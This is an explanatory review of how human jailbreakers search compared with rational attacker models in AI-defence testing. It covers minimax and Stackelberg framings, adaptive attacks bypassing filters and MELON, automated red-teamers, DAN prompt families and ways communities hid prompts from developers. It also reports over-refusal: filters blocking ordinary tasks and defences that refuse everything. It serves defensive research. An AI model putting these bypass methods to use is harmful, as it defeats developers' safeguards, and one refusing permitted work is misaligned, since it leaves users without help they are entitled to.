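# How real jailbreakers search compared with fully rational attacker models

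## What a jailbreaker is and what an attacker model specifies

A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI model produce something its developer has trained or configured it to refuse, such as hate speech or help with weapons. The models discussed here are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers test their defences against jailbreaks, and each test has to assume something about the attacker. Much of the research literature assumes an attacker who understands the defence and searches for the best possible attack on it. In jailbreak communities, contests and laboratory studies, however, people mostly copy from each other and give up early. This raises the question of whether developers waste effort by tuning a defence against a perfect optimiser.

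### Refusals, filters and red-teaming

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes the usual obstacles to jailbreaking. Developers train the model to refuse malicious requests and add filters, which are separate monitoring systems that can catch a harmful answer before the user sees it. Some companies also ban abusive accounts. A universal jailbreak gets past all of these defenses for a wide range of malicious requests. By then, testers at the Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found one for every system they had examined.

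Resistance to jailbreaks is a different property from ordinary safety. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the rewritten requests, possibly because they rejected anything that looked like a jailbreak.

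Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its harms before others do. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a public contest with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*), and OpenAI has built an automated attacker to use on its own models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*). Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. In their own simulations, changing only the written instructions, with the same attacking model and search method, shifted the success rate. Two teams that both report "red-teaming" a model may therefore have tested it against very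 different attackers.

### When the attacker is not the user

A jailbreaker is the user of the system. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone else, who hides instructions in material the model will read while working for the user, such as a web page or a document. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two attacks by whose intentions they defeat, which are the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in an injection.

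The distinction between jailbreaking and injection matters because several datasets on human attackers come from injection contests. These datasets can still show how people search, how long they persist and how much they copy. Their success rates may not carry over to jailbreaking, since an injector usually wants an action (a leaked file, an unauthorised email) and reaches the model by a different route.

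### The four parts of an attacker model

An attacker model is a stated assumption about an attacker's goal, access, query budget and decision rule.

The goal is what counts as success. Jailbreakers usually aim for what NIST calls "misuse enablement", which means getting around restrictions that the owner has placed on a system's use. This can range from getting one forbidden answer to finding a universal jailbreak.

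Access covers what the attacker can see and interact with, and what they know about the defence. Nasr and colleagues distinguish an attacker who has full access to the model's internals, one who sees the probabilities behind each output, and one who sees only the finished text.

The query budget is the number of attempts an attacker can or will make before stopping. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which covers attackers who copy a model by training another on its answers, specifies each attacker by the number of queries, the number of distinct prompts available, and the type of access. For jailbreakers, willingness to continue often matters more than the technical limit, because boredom may stop people well before they reach it.

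The decision rule is how the attacker chooses what to try next. Testers leave it unstated more easily than the other parts of an attacker model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, lists goals and capabilities in its threat model and describes the attacker simply as someone who minimises effort while making attacks as general as possible. *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the aim of a jailbreak attack as finding the prompt with the highest probability of success. This decision rule is very demanding because the candidates are all possible texts.

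Suppose that somebody wants a chatbot to write a scam email. A tester could describe this one person in two ways:

| Part | As a full optimiser | As a hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A usable scam email | A usable scam email |
| Access | The chat window, plus full knowledge of the refusal training and the filters | The chat window, plus whatever the refusals give away |
| Query budget | As many attempts as the attack needs | Perhaps fifteen attempts in one evening |
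| Decision rule | Compare all possible inputs and send the one with the highest expected payoff | Paste the request into a popular shared template; after a refusal, try another; stop at the first usable answer or when it gets tedious |

The hobbyist can still succeed. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an evaluation by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98 to 100% of the time, depending on the subject. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. Against safeguards this weak, the two columns of the table predict nearly the same outcome.

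In other cases the decision rule makes a large difference, and another FAR.AI project comes close to isolating its effect. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-chosen combinations of 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. It counted a combination as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous subject areas. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations (63) and 77% of the expert ones (385) were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% (18) and 46% (231). The pool of techniques and the access were the same, so nearly all of the gap comes from knowing which techniques to pick.

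Neither the experts nor random search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so better choosing did not help where the defence was strong enough against this whole pool. On the two weaker models, the experts did best in the subject areas where random search also did best (a rank correlation of 0.93), so they were exploiting the same weak spots more efficiently. However, the experts did not tailor their combinations to any particular model, and an attacker who adjusts to the target's replies might well find different weak spots.

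### Best responses and good-enough ones

A fully rational attacker knows the defence and always plays a best response to it, meaning the choice that gives the attacker the highest expected payoff against that defence. The idea comes from game theory. It is useful in practice because a tester who knows the defence and the payoffs can work out what such an attacker will do without observing anybody.

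Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of knowledge, time, attention and computing power. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who began to doubt the textbook account of rational choice in the 1930s. He was studying two agencies that jointly ran Milwaukee's playgrounds and quarrelled over how to divide the money. According to economic theory, they should have balanced the marginal return of maintenance against that of supervision, but nobody could calculate those returns.

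In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, published in 1955, Simon describes the "economic man" he wanted to replace, who has ample knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to compute which action will bring the highest attainable payoff. Simon's 1953 draft of the paper already contains his alternative. A person selling a house settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. A chess player looks for a good move, not necessarily the best one. In each case, the searcher stops at the first option that meets their level of aspiration. Simon later named this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

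The draft also describes what people can do when good options are hard to find. They can lower their aspiration or consider a wider range of options, and Simon expected more persistent searchers to rely more on widening the range. A jailbreaker who has been refused ten times might settle for a vaguer answer or, if more persistent, look for more templates.

Satisficing fits jailbreaking well in that an attacker who needs a single answer has little reason to continue after getting it, though this is as true of an optimiser as of a hobbyist. The two differ in the order in which they try things and in when they quit. Satisficing fits less well as a way to predict that order. Simon admitted in the draft that he had no theory to predict which alternatives a chess player would examine first, so a tester has to observe people to learn which templates they will try.

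In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) credited game theory with enormous conceptual clarification "without providing satisfactory descriptions of actual human behavior". His evidence came from firms and public agencies, and attackers might behave differently, but it still puts the burden of proof on anyone who uses a best response to predict what people will do.

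### Two ways of counting success

Studies of attackers report success in two ways, which can give very different results. The per-attempt success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The solve rate is the share of attacker-target pairs in which the attacker eventually succeeds.

In a hypothetical case, ten people attack the same chatbot. Eight of them first succeed on their fiftieth attempt and then stop, and the other two give up after fifty failures. That makes 8 successes in 500 attempts, a per-attempt rate of 1.6%, but the solve rate, the share of people who succeed, is 80%. A developer who saw only one of these rates might think the defence nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on which one it was.

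The per-attempt rate can also be higher than the solve rate. Suppose nine people give up after 20 failures each, while the tenth finds a working template on the twentieth attempt and then uses it successfully 300 more times. There are again 500 attempts, and 301 succeed, so the per-attempt rate is about 60%. The solve rate is 10%, because only one of the ten people succeeded.

An attacker's solve rate depends on both the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1.6% chance of working, an attacker who stops after 10 attempts would succeed about 15% of the time, and one who stops after 100 about 80% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a person may resend a failed template with only a word changed, so this calculation is at best a rough guide. But it shows why a solve rate means little without the query budget. The 18.65% that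 Maple and colleagues report is close to a per-attempt figure, because each prompt is a single message with no follow-up.

### Which attacker to assume

Security practice has assumed the strongest attacker since the nineteenth century, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Nasr and colleagues apply this principle to language models. They give their attackers large amounts of computing power because they want to know whether a defence is effective, which they treat as a separate question from how hard it is to break. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. They have good reason to be this strict, because researchers who test only against fixed lists of old attacks can easily conclude that a defence works, and adaptive attackers have repeatedly broken defences that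 passed such tests.

Behavioural research studies the attackers who turn up, measuring their habits and how much a defence reduces the harm they do. Two tests by the UK AI Security Institute show that a worst-case verdict leaves out how hard a defence is to break. The Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. The earlier system took them 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the later one took over 7 hours and a new attack. Both defences failed by the worst-case standard, but a hobbyist with a handful of shared templates may be able to jailbreak the first system and very probably not the second. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

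The behavioural approach can also miss some attackers. In *Jailbreaking*, an undated article from a security group at KU Leuven, Van hamme argues that malicious actors use the easiest method available, which for many is to run a freely downloadable model that someone has already altered to remove its refusals. If he is right, some of the more serious attackers never appear in records of jailbreaking, and an attacker model fitted to those records describes the people who enjoy jailbreaking or have no better option.

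Defending against the strongest attacker is worthwhile if the defence holds, because a weaker attacker with the same goal and access can't do anything the strongest one couldn't. But on the Institute's evidence, a good enough expert could get through every system it had tested by late 2025. A developer with limited staff then has to choose which weakness to close first. The choice depends on how many attackers of each kind there are and how much harm each success does. One expert who gets real help with a biological weapon could do more harm than a very large number of hobbyists who get help with scam emails.

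## Testing a defence against the strongest attacker

A tester who adopts the worst-case standard must first define the strongest attack. Chen and colleagues define it as the prompt most likely to succeed. An automatic judge reads the harmful request and the model's reply and decides whether the attack succeeded. They use a probability because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can work on one try and fail on the next.

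### The minimax problem

Let *s(p, d)* be the probability that prompt *p* succeeds against defence *d*. The attacker picks *p* to make this number as large as possible. The developer picks the defence whose largest value is smallest:

$$\min_{d}\ \max_{p}\ s(p,d)$$

The solution is the minimax defence. Suppose a developer can choose between two defences and attackers have two kinds of attack, with these invented success rates:

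| | Shared template | Attack written for this defence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 2% | 60% | 60% |
| Defence B | 10% | 30% | 30% |

Defence B is the minimax choice because its worst case is 30% rather than 60%. Someone who picks attacks at random, or copies a friend's, will succeed against it between 10% and 30% of the time, because an average of two numbers lies between them. However many prompts there are, every prompt and every mixture of prompts succeeds against the minimax defence with probability at most *v*, where *v* is that defence's worst case.

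The best argument for testing against a fully rational attacker is that a defence chosen on that assumption keeps its guarantee even if the real attackers are careless or lazy. The guarantee requires a zero-sum game, in which the developer loses whatever the attacker gains. If the developer's losses don't match the attacker's gains, an attacker who makes mistakes can do more damage than a rational one.

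The guarantee is also only an upper bound. If 95% of attackers paste the shared template and 5% write their own attack, defence A lets through 4.9% of attempts and defence B 11%. A developer who picks B accepts more successful attacks overall in return for protection against the best attackers.

A model that refuses every request is safe against any attacker, so the problem makes sense only if usefulness counts too. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) presents a method for training an attacking and a defending model against each other, in which the defender's replies are scored for both safety and helpfulness and a bare refusal scores zero. The paper proves that the defender will answer every prompt safely if the two models reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.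 The defender can always score zero by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt produced a negative average, the attacker would switch to it, so no such prompt exists at equilibrium.

The paper acknowledges that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. *MAGIC* (2026), which treats the problem as a game with alternating moves, adds that the proof covers only the average score for each prompt. An occasional harmful reply could therefore go unnoticed among many good ones.

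### Who moves first and what the attacker knows

Developers and jailbreakers are roughly like the two players in a Stackelberg game. The developer commits first by releasing a model with its safeguards, and attackers then probe it for as long as they like. An attacker who chooses after seeing the defence can do at least as well as one who had to choose beforehand, and often better. The title of Nasr and colleagues' paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, refers to this advantage.

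Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker also knows the design before attacking. A cipher can still be secure because its security depends on a key, which the owner can easily change. A language model's safeguards usually have no equivalent of a key, so the developer can't restore a filter's security this way once an attacker understands how it works.

Some defences try to keep part of their design secret from attackers. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden dummy task. If the model takes the same actions in both runs, MELON attributes them to instructions planted in the material the model is reading. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with an automated search, which succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this mechanism and 95% of the time with full details of the defence.

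### A Stackelberg model of jailbreaking

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) applies the Stackelberg order of moves within a single conversation. In each round the model commits to a reply, and the attacker reads it before writing the next prompt. A jailbreak scores +1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender, and any other ending scores 0 for both.

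In principle, one can solve this game by working backwards from the last round. For each reply the model might give, the defender finds the attacker's best follow-up, then chooses the reply whose best follow-up does the least damage. Steering the conversation towards a safer subject, which looks harmless, can then rank below a flat refusal because it keeps the conversation going and may give the attacker something to build on.

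Nobody can test every possible prompt, so Han and Zhu's defence, the Purple Agent, explores a sample using rapidly-exploring random trees, a method from robot path-planning. Starting from a harmless prompt, the agent generates a random candidate, finds the most similar prompt it has already tried, and writes a new one that lies between the two in meaning. It abandons branches that end in refusal and extends the others. Whenever a prompt produces a jailbreak, either in the real conversation or in a simulated continuation, the agent stores it and afterwards blocks any prompt very close to it in meaning.

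Han and Zhu say that the defence has reached a "local ε-equilibrium" when the current prompt fails and the prompts sampled around it have an average success rate of at most ε, a small margin. They take this to mean that the attacker gains nothing by searching nearby. However, a fully rational attacker would use the best nearby prompt, however rare it is. Suppose that one nearby prompt in a thousand always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.1%, so the defence meets the condition with ε set at 1%, yet an attacker who finds that prompt succeeds every time. The condition also doesn't cover prompts further away. It describes safety against someone who tries nearby variations at random, a much weaker claim than the minimax guarantee.

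In the experiments, the defence reduced the number of jailbreaks but didn't eliminate them. On DeepSeek-V3, the stronger of two automated searches found an average of 79.0 jailbreaks in 200 rounds without the defence and 39.4 with it. On Llama-3.1-70B, the same search found 33.8 in 100 rounds without the defence and 27.2 with it. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocked prompts that ordinary users would lose little, but they didn't test the agent on harmless requests. Their payoffs also include no penalty for blocking a conversation, so a model that refused everything would play the game perfectly.

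### How testers look for a best response

Since testers can't check every prompt, they approximate the attacker's best response by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues describe a four-step loop that most such attacks share. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores each by how close it came to succeeding, selects the most promising, and updates how it produces the next batch. The researchers ran four versions of this loop.

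Gradient methods use the model's internals to calculate which small changes to a prompt would make the harmful answer more likely. They worked very well against image classifiers, where an attacker can alter a pixel by a tiny amount. Words can't be altered this way, and Nasr and colleagues consider these methods unreliable for text. They also need a lot of computation. One standard method takes 500 steps, with 512 queries at each step, to adjust a prompt ending of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

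Reinforcement learning trains a separate language model to attack. In Nasr and colleagues' version, this model had five tries per session and received the target's reply and a score after each one. It went through 32 sessions for each target, and the training then made the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the model also received the section of each defence's paper that explained how the defence worked.

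LLM-guided search improves the prompts without changing the attacking model. The program keeps a pool of earlier attempts and uses a language model to generate better ones from a sample of them and their scores. A second model grades each result from 1 to 10, because a pass or fail grade would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) argues that keeping the attacking model fixed limits how far it can adapt to a particular target.

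People go through the same loop when they read a refusal, guess at the reason and rewrite the prompt.

An automated attacker maximises its score, but a high score does not always mean that an attack succeeded. Against one defence, the attacking model used by Nasr and colleagues learned to score highly by repeating a phrase, which revealed nothing about the defence. They therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

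### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues, in October 2025, tested 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually on a static test set or against a generic automated attack with a small budget. The adaptive attacks gave very different results:

| Type of defence | Defences | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
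| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95–99% |
| Training on example attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90–94% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, MELON up to 95% |

The contrast with static testing is clearest in Nasr and colleagues' tests of MetaSecAlign, where a fixed attack template succeeded 5% of the time and their search succeeded 96% of the time.

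Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks. The attacking model trained by reinforcement learning beat RPO 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers 100% of the time. The other ten were tested against prompt injections, so there is less evidence on jailbreaking than the headline suggests, though it supports the same conclusion.

The results also depended on the underlying model. The table's figures for the filters come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which the search succeeded every time without an added defence. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack, and the defences did help it. The search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 56% with Model Armor, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would raise these rates too.

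Some defences slowed the search even where they failed to stop it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. A persistent program made those queries, and the medians exclude failed searches. Still, more than tripling the number of attempts might stop a hobbyist who gives up after fifteen. Nasr and colleagues say that filters can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, although they don't consider any of the filters secure.

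### What the filters cost ordinary users

The same tests measured how many ordinary tasks each system completed as an assistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% without a defence, but 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI, because the filters wrongly flagged harmless material as attacks. It completed 59% with Model Armor and 72% with PromptGuard, but the search got past PromptGuard 94% of the time.

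PIGuard resisted the search better than any other filter, but it also blocked nearly half of the work the model would otherwise have done. Nasr and colleagues doubt it would remain as resistant if it were tuned to raise fewer false alarms. Few companies would deploy an assistant that fails at so many ordinary tasks, so PIGuard's 71% probably makes it look more resistant than it would be in practice.

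### Comparing people with the search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants wrote prompt injections for 40 challenges. Participants could see the model's reasoning and actions on each submission, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place. They beat every challenge, even though they had less information than Kerckhoffs's principle assumes an attacker has.

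Most of their submissions failed. With MELON in place, between 0.0% and 2.4% succeeded, depending on the model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a higher share of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). The filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference more likely reflects who was submitting and what they had already learned. Nasr and colleagues warn that many submissions may have come from beginners or from people sending the same thing repeatedly, which makes the average attempt a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do.

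The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common, all of them prompt injections:

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios beaten |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| LLM-guided search, up to 800 queries each | 69% |

The top row counts a scenario as beaten if anybody beat it, while the search ran only once on each scenario, without restarts. Pooling can make many weak attackers look very strong. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of beating a scenario, at least one of them would succeed more than 99% of the time. Nasr and colleagues note that the search's results varied a lot between runs and that it would probably have done much better with several attempts.

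The comparison with individuals is fairer, but only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The search did better than two of them, and the third beat it by about two scenarios. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, whereas the search treated them all alike. Nasr and colleagues would have preferred to give everyone the same number of attempts at each scenario.

The search missed weaknesses that somebody could find. It failed on nine of the 29 scenarios, and a tester who had relied on it alone might have called those nine secure. However, these results don't show that a typical person was a better attacker than the search.

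### Why every search gives a lower bound

Whatever prompt *p′* a search finds, its success rate can't exceed that of the best possible prompt:

$$s(p',d)\ \le\ \max_{p}\ s(p,d)$$

A high success rate therefore proves that a defence is weak, but a low one may only mean that the search was weak. The minimax guarantee depends on the right-hand side of this inequality, and testers can only measure the left. Human testers can also miss attacks that work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed a fully automated attack that got past an Anthropic defence after more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had produced only one full break.

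Automated attackers improved quickly in 2026, and each improvement showed that earlier tests had understated the worst case. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote new attack algorithms on their own, with full access to the target's internals. On held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, these attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time against one safety model, while no existing algorithm tested against the same model exceeded 50%. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

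OpenAI's GPT-Red learned to attack by playing against many defending models at once. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a public injection contest. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. This may not be a true reversal of the 2025 result, because the two studies score people differently. Nasr and colleagues credited the crowd with its best attack on each scenario, while the GPT-Red comparison appears to use the average human attack. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. GPT-Red also had less training on jailbreaks than on injections.

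For jailbreaks, the best evidence comes from Anvil, an automated red-teaming system that Anthropic built on its model Claude. Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity tests and tied with them in the other, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). It did so within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026). In one contest on a biosecurity filter, people had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight test questions, 智东西 reported. These large differences make it hard to maintain the 2025 view that skilled people are generally the stronger attackers. The evidence isn't fully independent of the earlier study, since Nasr also worked on GPT-Red and his co-author Chawin Sitawarin on Anvil.

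A stronger optimiser can still miss attacks, because a model rewarded for success may settle on a few tricks that work and stop exploring. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that, in three training runs, an automated attacker's prompts became 37–39% less varied while its success rate stayed above the starting level. Changes in prompt length accounted for part of the fall in variety. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar narrowing when they trained against a single defender, so they used many.

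Stopping too early also hides weaknesses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li found that an automated attacker's opening message succeeded only 0–1% of the time in a benchmark of 21 scenarios. A test that ended there would have made the defence look nearly perfect without measuring how it handles an attacker who reads the reply and tries again. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that could revise its prompt after each reply did better than one that used the same number of queries on unrelated attempts.

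Results are hardest to interpret when a model has trained against the attacker testing it. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, the kind that a user types into the chat. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on indirect injections that they had kept out of its training, including the most successful half of GPT-Red's attacks and some new settings. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these, depending on the test, though grading errors account for some of the failures. The 0.05% failure rate shows that GPT-5.6 Sol learned to resist one very strong attacker, but it gives little idea of how the model would fare against an equally strong one that attacks differently.

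## How jailbreak communities find and share prompts

Someone who wants a jailbreak can skip most of the search by copying a prompt that someone else has posted. The most detailed record of this sharing covers December 2022 to December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. The models of that period are obsolete and the best-known forum has closed, so the success rates from that year are out of date, but the habits of the people involved are more likely to have lasted.

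### Who posted jailbreaks in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' tags. Three people then labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

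The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 (78.7%) shared only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active, a Discord account, shared 36 over 250 days and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

The 28 persistent accounts made up 3.5% of all accounts but, at nine prompts each, posted about 250 prompts, or 18% of the collection. The one-time posters would account for about 45% if each shared a single prompt. A tester who modelled only the persistent accounts would therefore miss most of the prompts in circulation.

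Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the people sharing jailbreaks were amateurs, which is plausible. They found that 78.7% of the accounts shared a jailbreak prompt only once, but this doesn't show that people give up after one attempt. Someone who posted once may have spent a week on the prompt or copied it from another forum in a minute. One person can also run several accounts.

These figures leave out people who only read and copy prompts. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members in 2023, but the jailbreaks that the researchers found there came from only 183 accounts, or 1.4% of the membership. Many of the other members were probably inactive. However, anyone who copied a prompt from the forum and used it privately left no trace, and this may well have been the most common way of jailbreaking a chatbot.

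### How a prompt spreads

To trace copying, Shen and colleagues measured how many single-character edits it would take to turn each jailbreak into each of the others. They linked the pairs that were similar enough, and a clustering algorithm sorted the prompts into 131 families. Most families were tiny:

| | Small families | Large families |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the family | Fewer than nine (90.84% of families) | More than nine |
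| Average number of sources | 2 | 7 |
| Average number of accounts | 2 | 24 |
| Average time in circulation | 42 days | 208 days |

Shen and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects how well the prompts worked. People pass on a prompt that works and write variants of it, while one that nobody picks up soon disappears. Part of the difference comes from family size alone, since a family with more prompts will usually have more authors and a longer gap between first and last appearance. But the comments under the posts were often about whether a prompt worked, which suggests that members tested each other's prompts and shared the results.

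The oldest and most widespread of the large prompt families comes from DAN ("do anything now"), a role-play in which ChatGPT is told to act as a character without rules. The family's first prompt in the collection appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later, and the family died out after October, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it. By then other people had written longer templates. Prompts in one later family averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the DAN family.

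Prompts usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites last, after an average of 23 days. A developer who watched the forums could have seen many prompts about three weeks before they reached a wider public. This advantage was shrinking by the end of the study. Discord and Reddit supplied at least 62% of new jailbreak prompts each month until August 2023, but from September the websites supplied more than 75%. Two of the newest large families of prompts appeared only on FlowGPT, a site where users publish prompts for others to run.

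One family of prompts stayed on Discord much longer, taking 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the comments, Shen and colleagues found users asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Much as a rational attacker would, these jailbreakers anticipated the developer's reaction and gave up the credit for a popular post to keep the prompt working longer.

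### How well the copied prompts worked

Shen and colleagues also tested five prompts from each of the 11 main families on 390 questions that broke OpenAI's rules, repeating each question five times. On GPT-3.5, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and the best one succeeded 99.8% of the time. Prompts written for ChatGPT often worked on other companies' models too. A hobbyist who picked one of these 55 prompts at random would usually have succeeded on the first try, and a perfect optimiser could have raised the success rate by only about 31 percentage points. These figures somewhat overstate how much the prompts helped, because the models answered many of the questions without any jailbreak.

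People still didn't always choose well. GPT-3.5 wrote a series of political campaign emails when the researchers asked directly, but it refused the same request inside a shared template because the template cast it as a character whose only purpose was sexual. An attacker playing a best response would have noticed that the direct request worked and left out the template. The newest prompt families weren't reliably the strongest either, so always using the latest prompt would not have been a good rule.

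In November 2023, OpenAI released an update that pushed about 71% of the tested prompts below a 10% success rate, so most shared prompts stopped working for hobbyists who only copied them. But the defence was sensitive to exact wording. When the researchers changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, their success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. A static test set would have missed this adaptation, which anyone willing to reword a paragraph could make.

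### What practitioners said about their work

Posts don't show why people jailbreak or when they stop. For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie and colleagues (2025) asked 28 people who were openly publishing their attacks on language models. They held the interviews in late 2022 and early 2023 and invited participants to demonstrate an attack on a shared screen. The group included professors, security testers, an artist and a cannabis farm's inventory manager.

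Most of them jailbroke models in their own time because they were curious or enjoyed it. Many also worried about what the models might do and wanted to show the public that the safeguards were weak. Some had professional reasons, and many liked the attention a good example attracted online. About 100,000 people saw one person's post.

These motives make the attacker's goal hard to specify. One participant asked a language model for a fight between two fictional characters and got a scene in which they discussed their feelings and hugged. He found this funnier than what he had wanted and was happy with it. His attempt would count as a failure in an attacker model with a fixed payoff.

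Most participants other than the professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a day if they meant to write about it. They stopped when the output was "good enough", which is close to Herbert Simon's satisficing, though the threshold depended on the person. Professionals looked for ways a model could fail, while hobbyists often just wanted it to do what they asked. Participants also disagreed about how to count successes. One described people who regenerate a reply 100 times, get 12 toxic answers and call the model 12% toxic. That is a per-attempt rate, and someone who needed only one toxic answer would have stopped at the first.

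Participants mostly improvised their searches. One described a "trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Others relied on intuition about which approach would work. Most had no organised record of their prompts or the replies, although many thought they should. Without records, people can easily repeat an idea that has already failed or forget one that nearly worked. Some participants were more systematic. One listed 10 or 20 approaches along one side of a spreadsheet and sensitive attributes, such as race and gender, along the other, then worked through the combinations.

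The participants did much of their searching together. They swapped ideas in group chats and on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. One participant compared this to improvised theatre, where everyone keeps returning to the same idea, and thought the active core on Twitter was about a dozen people. Professionals copied tricks too. One team started from an academic framework for attacking AI systems, found that it didn't suit systems that produce text, and went back to collecting tricks from Twitter.

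Inie and colleagues avoid percentages because they wanted to map the activity, not estimate how common each habit was. They defined the activity as non-malicious, recruited people who shared their work openly, and acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. The interviews are therefore good evidence about enthusiasts in the first months of ChatGPT but provide almost no evidence about criminals.

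### Is there a ceiling on human ingenuity?

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) argue in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* that ordinary attackers are "stuck" at a level of complexity close to that of normal conversation. If so, developers could plan for a stable level of human attack rather than an endless arms race.

The researchers started with 2,224,629 conversations from six public datasets. Most came from general chatbot users, and the rest included conversations from two red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON and from a site where people posted their wildest chats. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the messages. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages were toxic, as an unsuccessful one if only the user's were, and as normal otherwise. The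 researchers drew a balanced sample of 103,981 conversations and compared the user's messages on 12 measures, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how much the text could be compressed.

With so much data, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so Creo and colleagues relied on an effect size called Cliff's delta. For a value *X* drawn at random from one group and a value *Y* from the other, it is

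$$\delta = P(X>Y) - P(X<Y)$$

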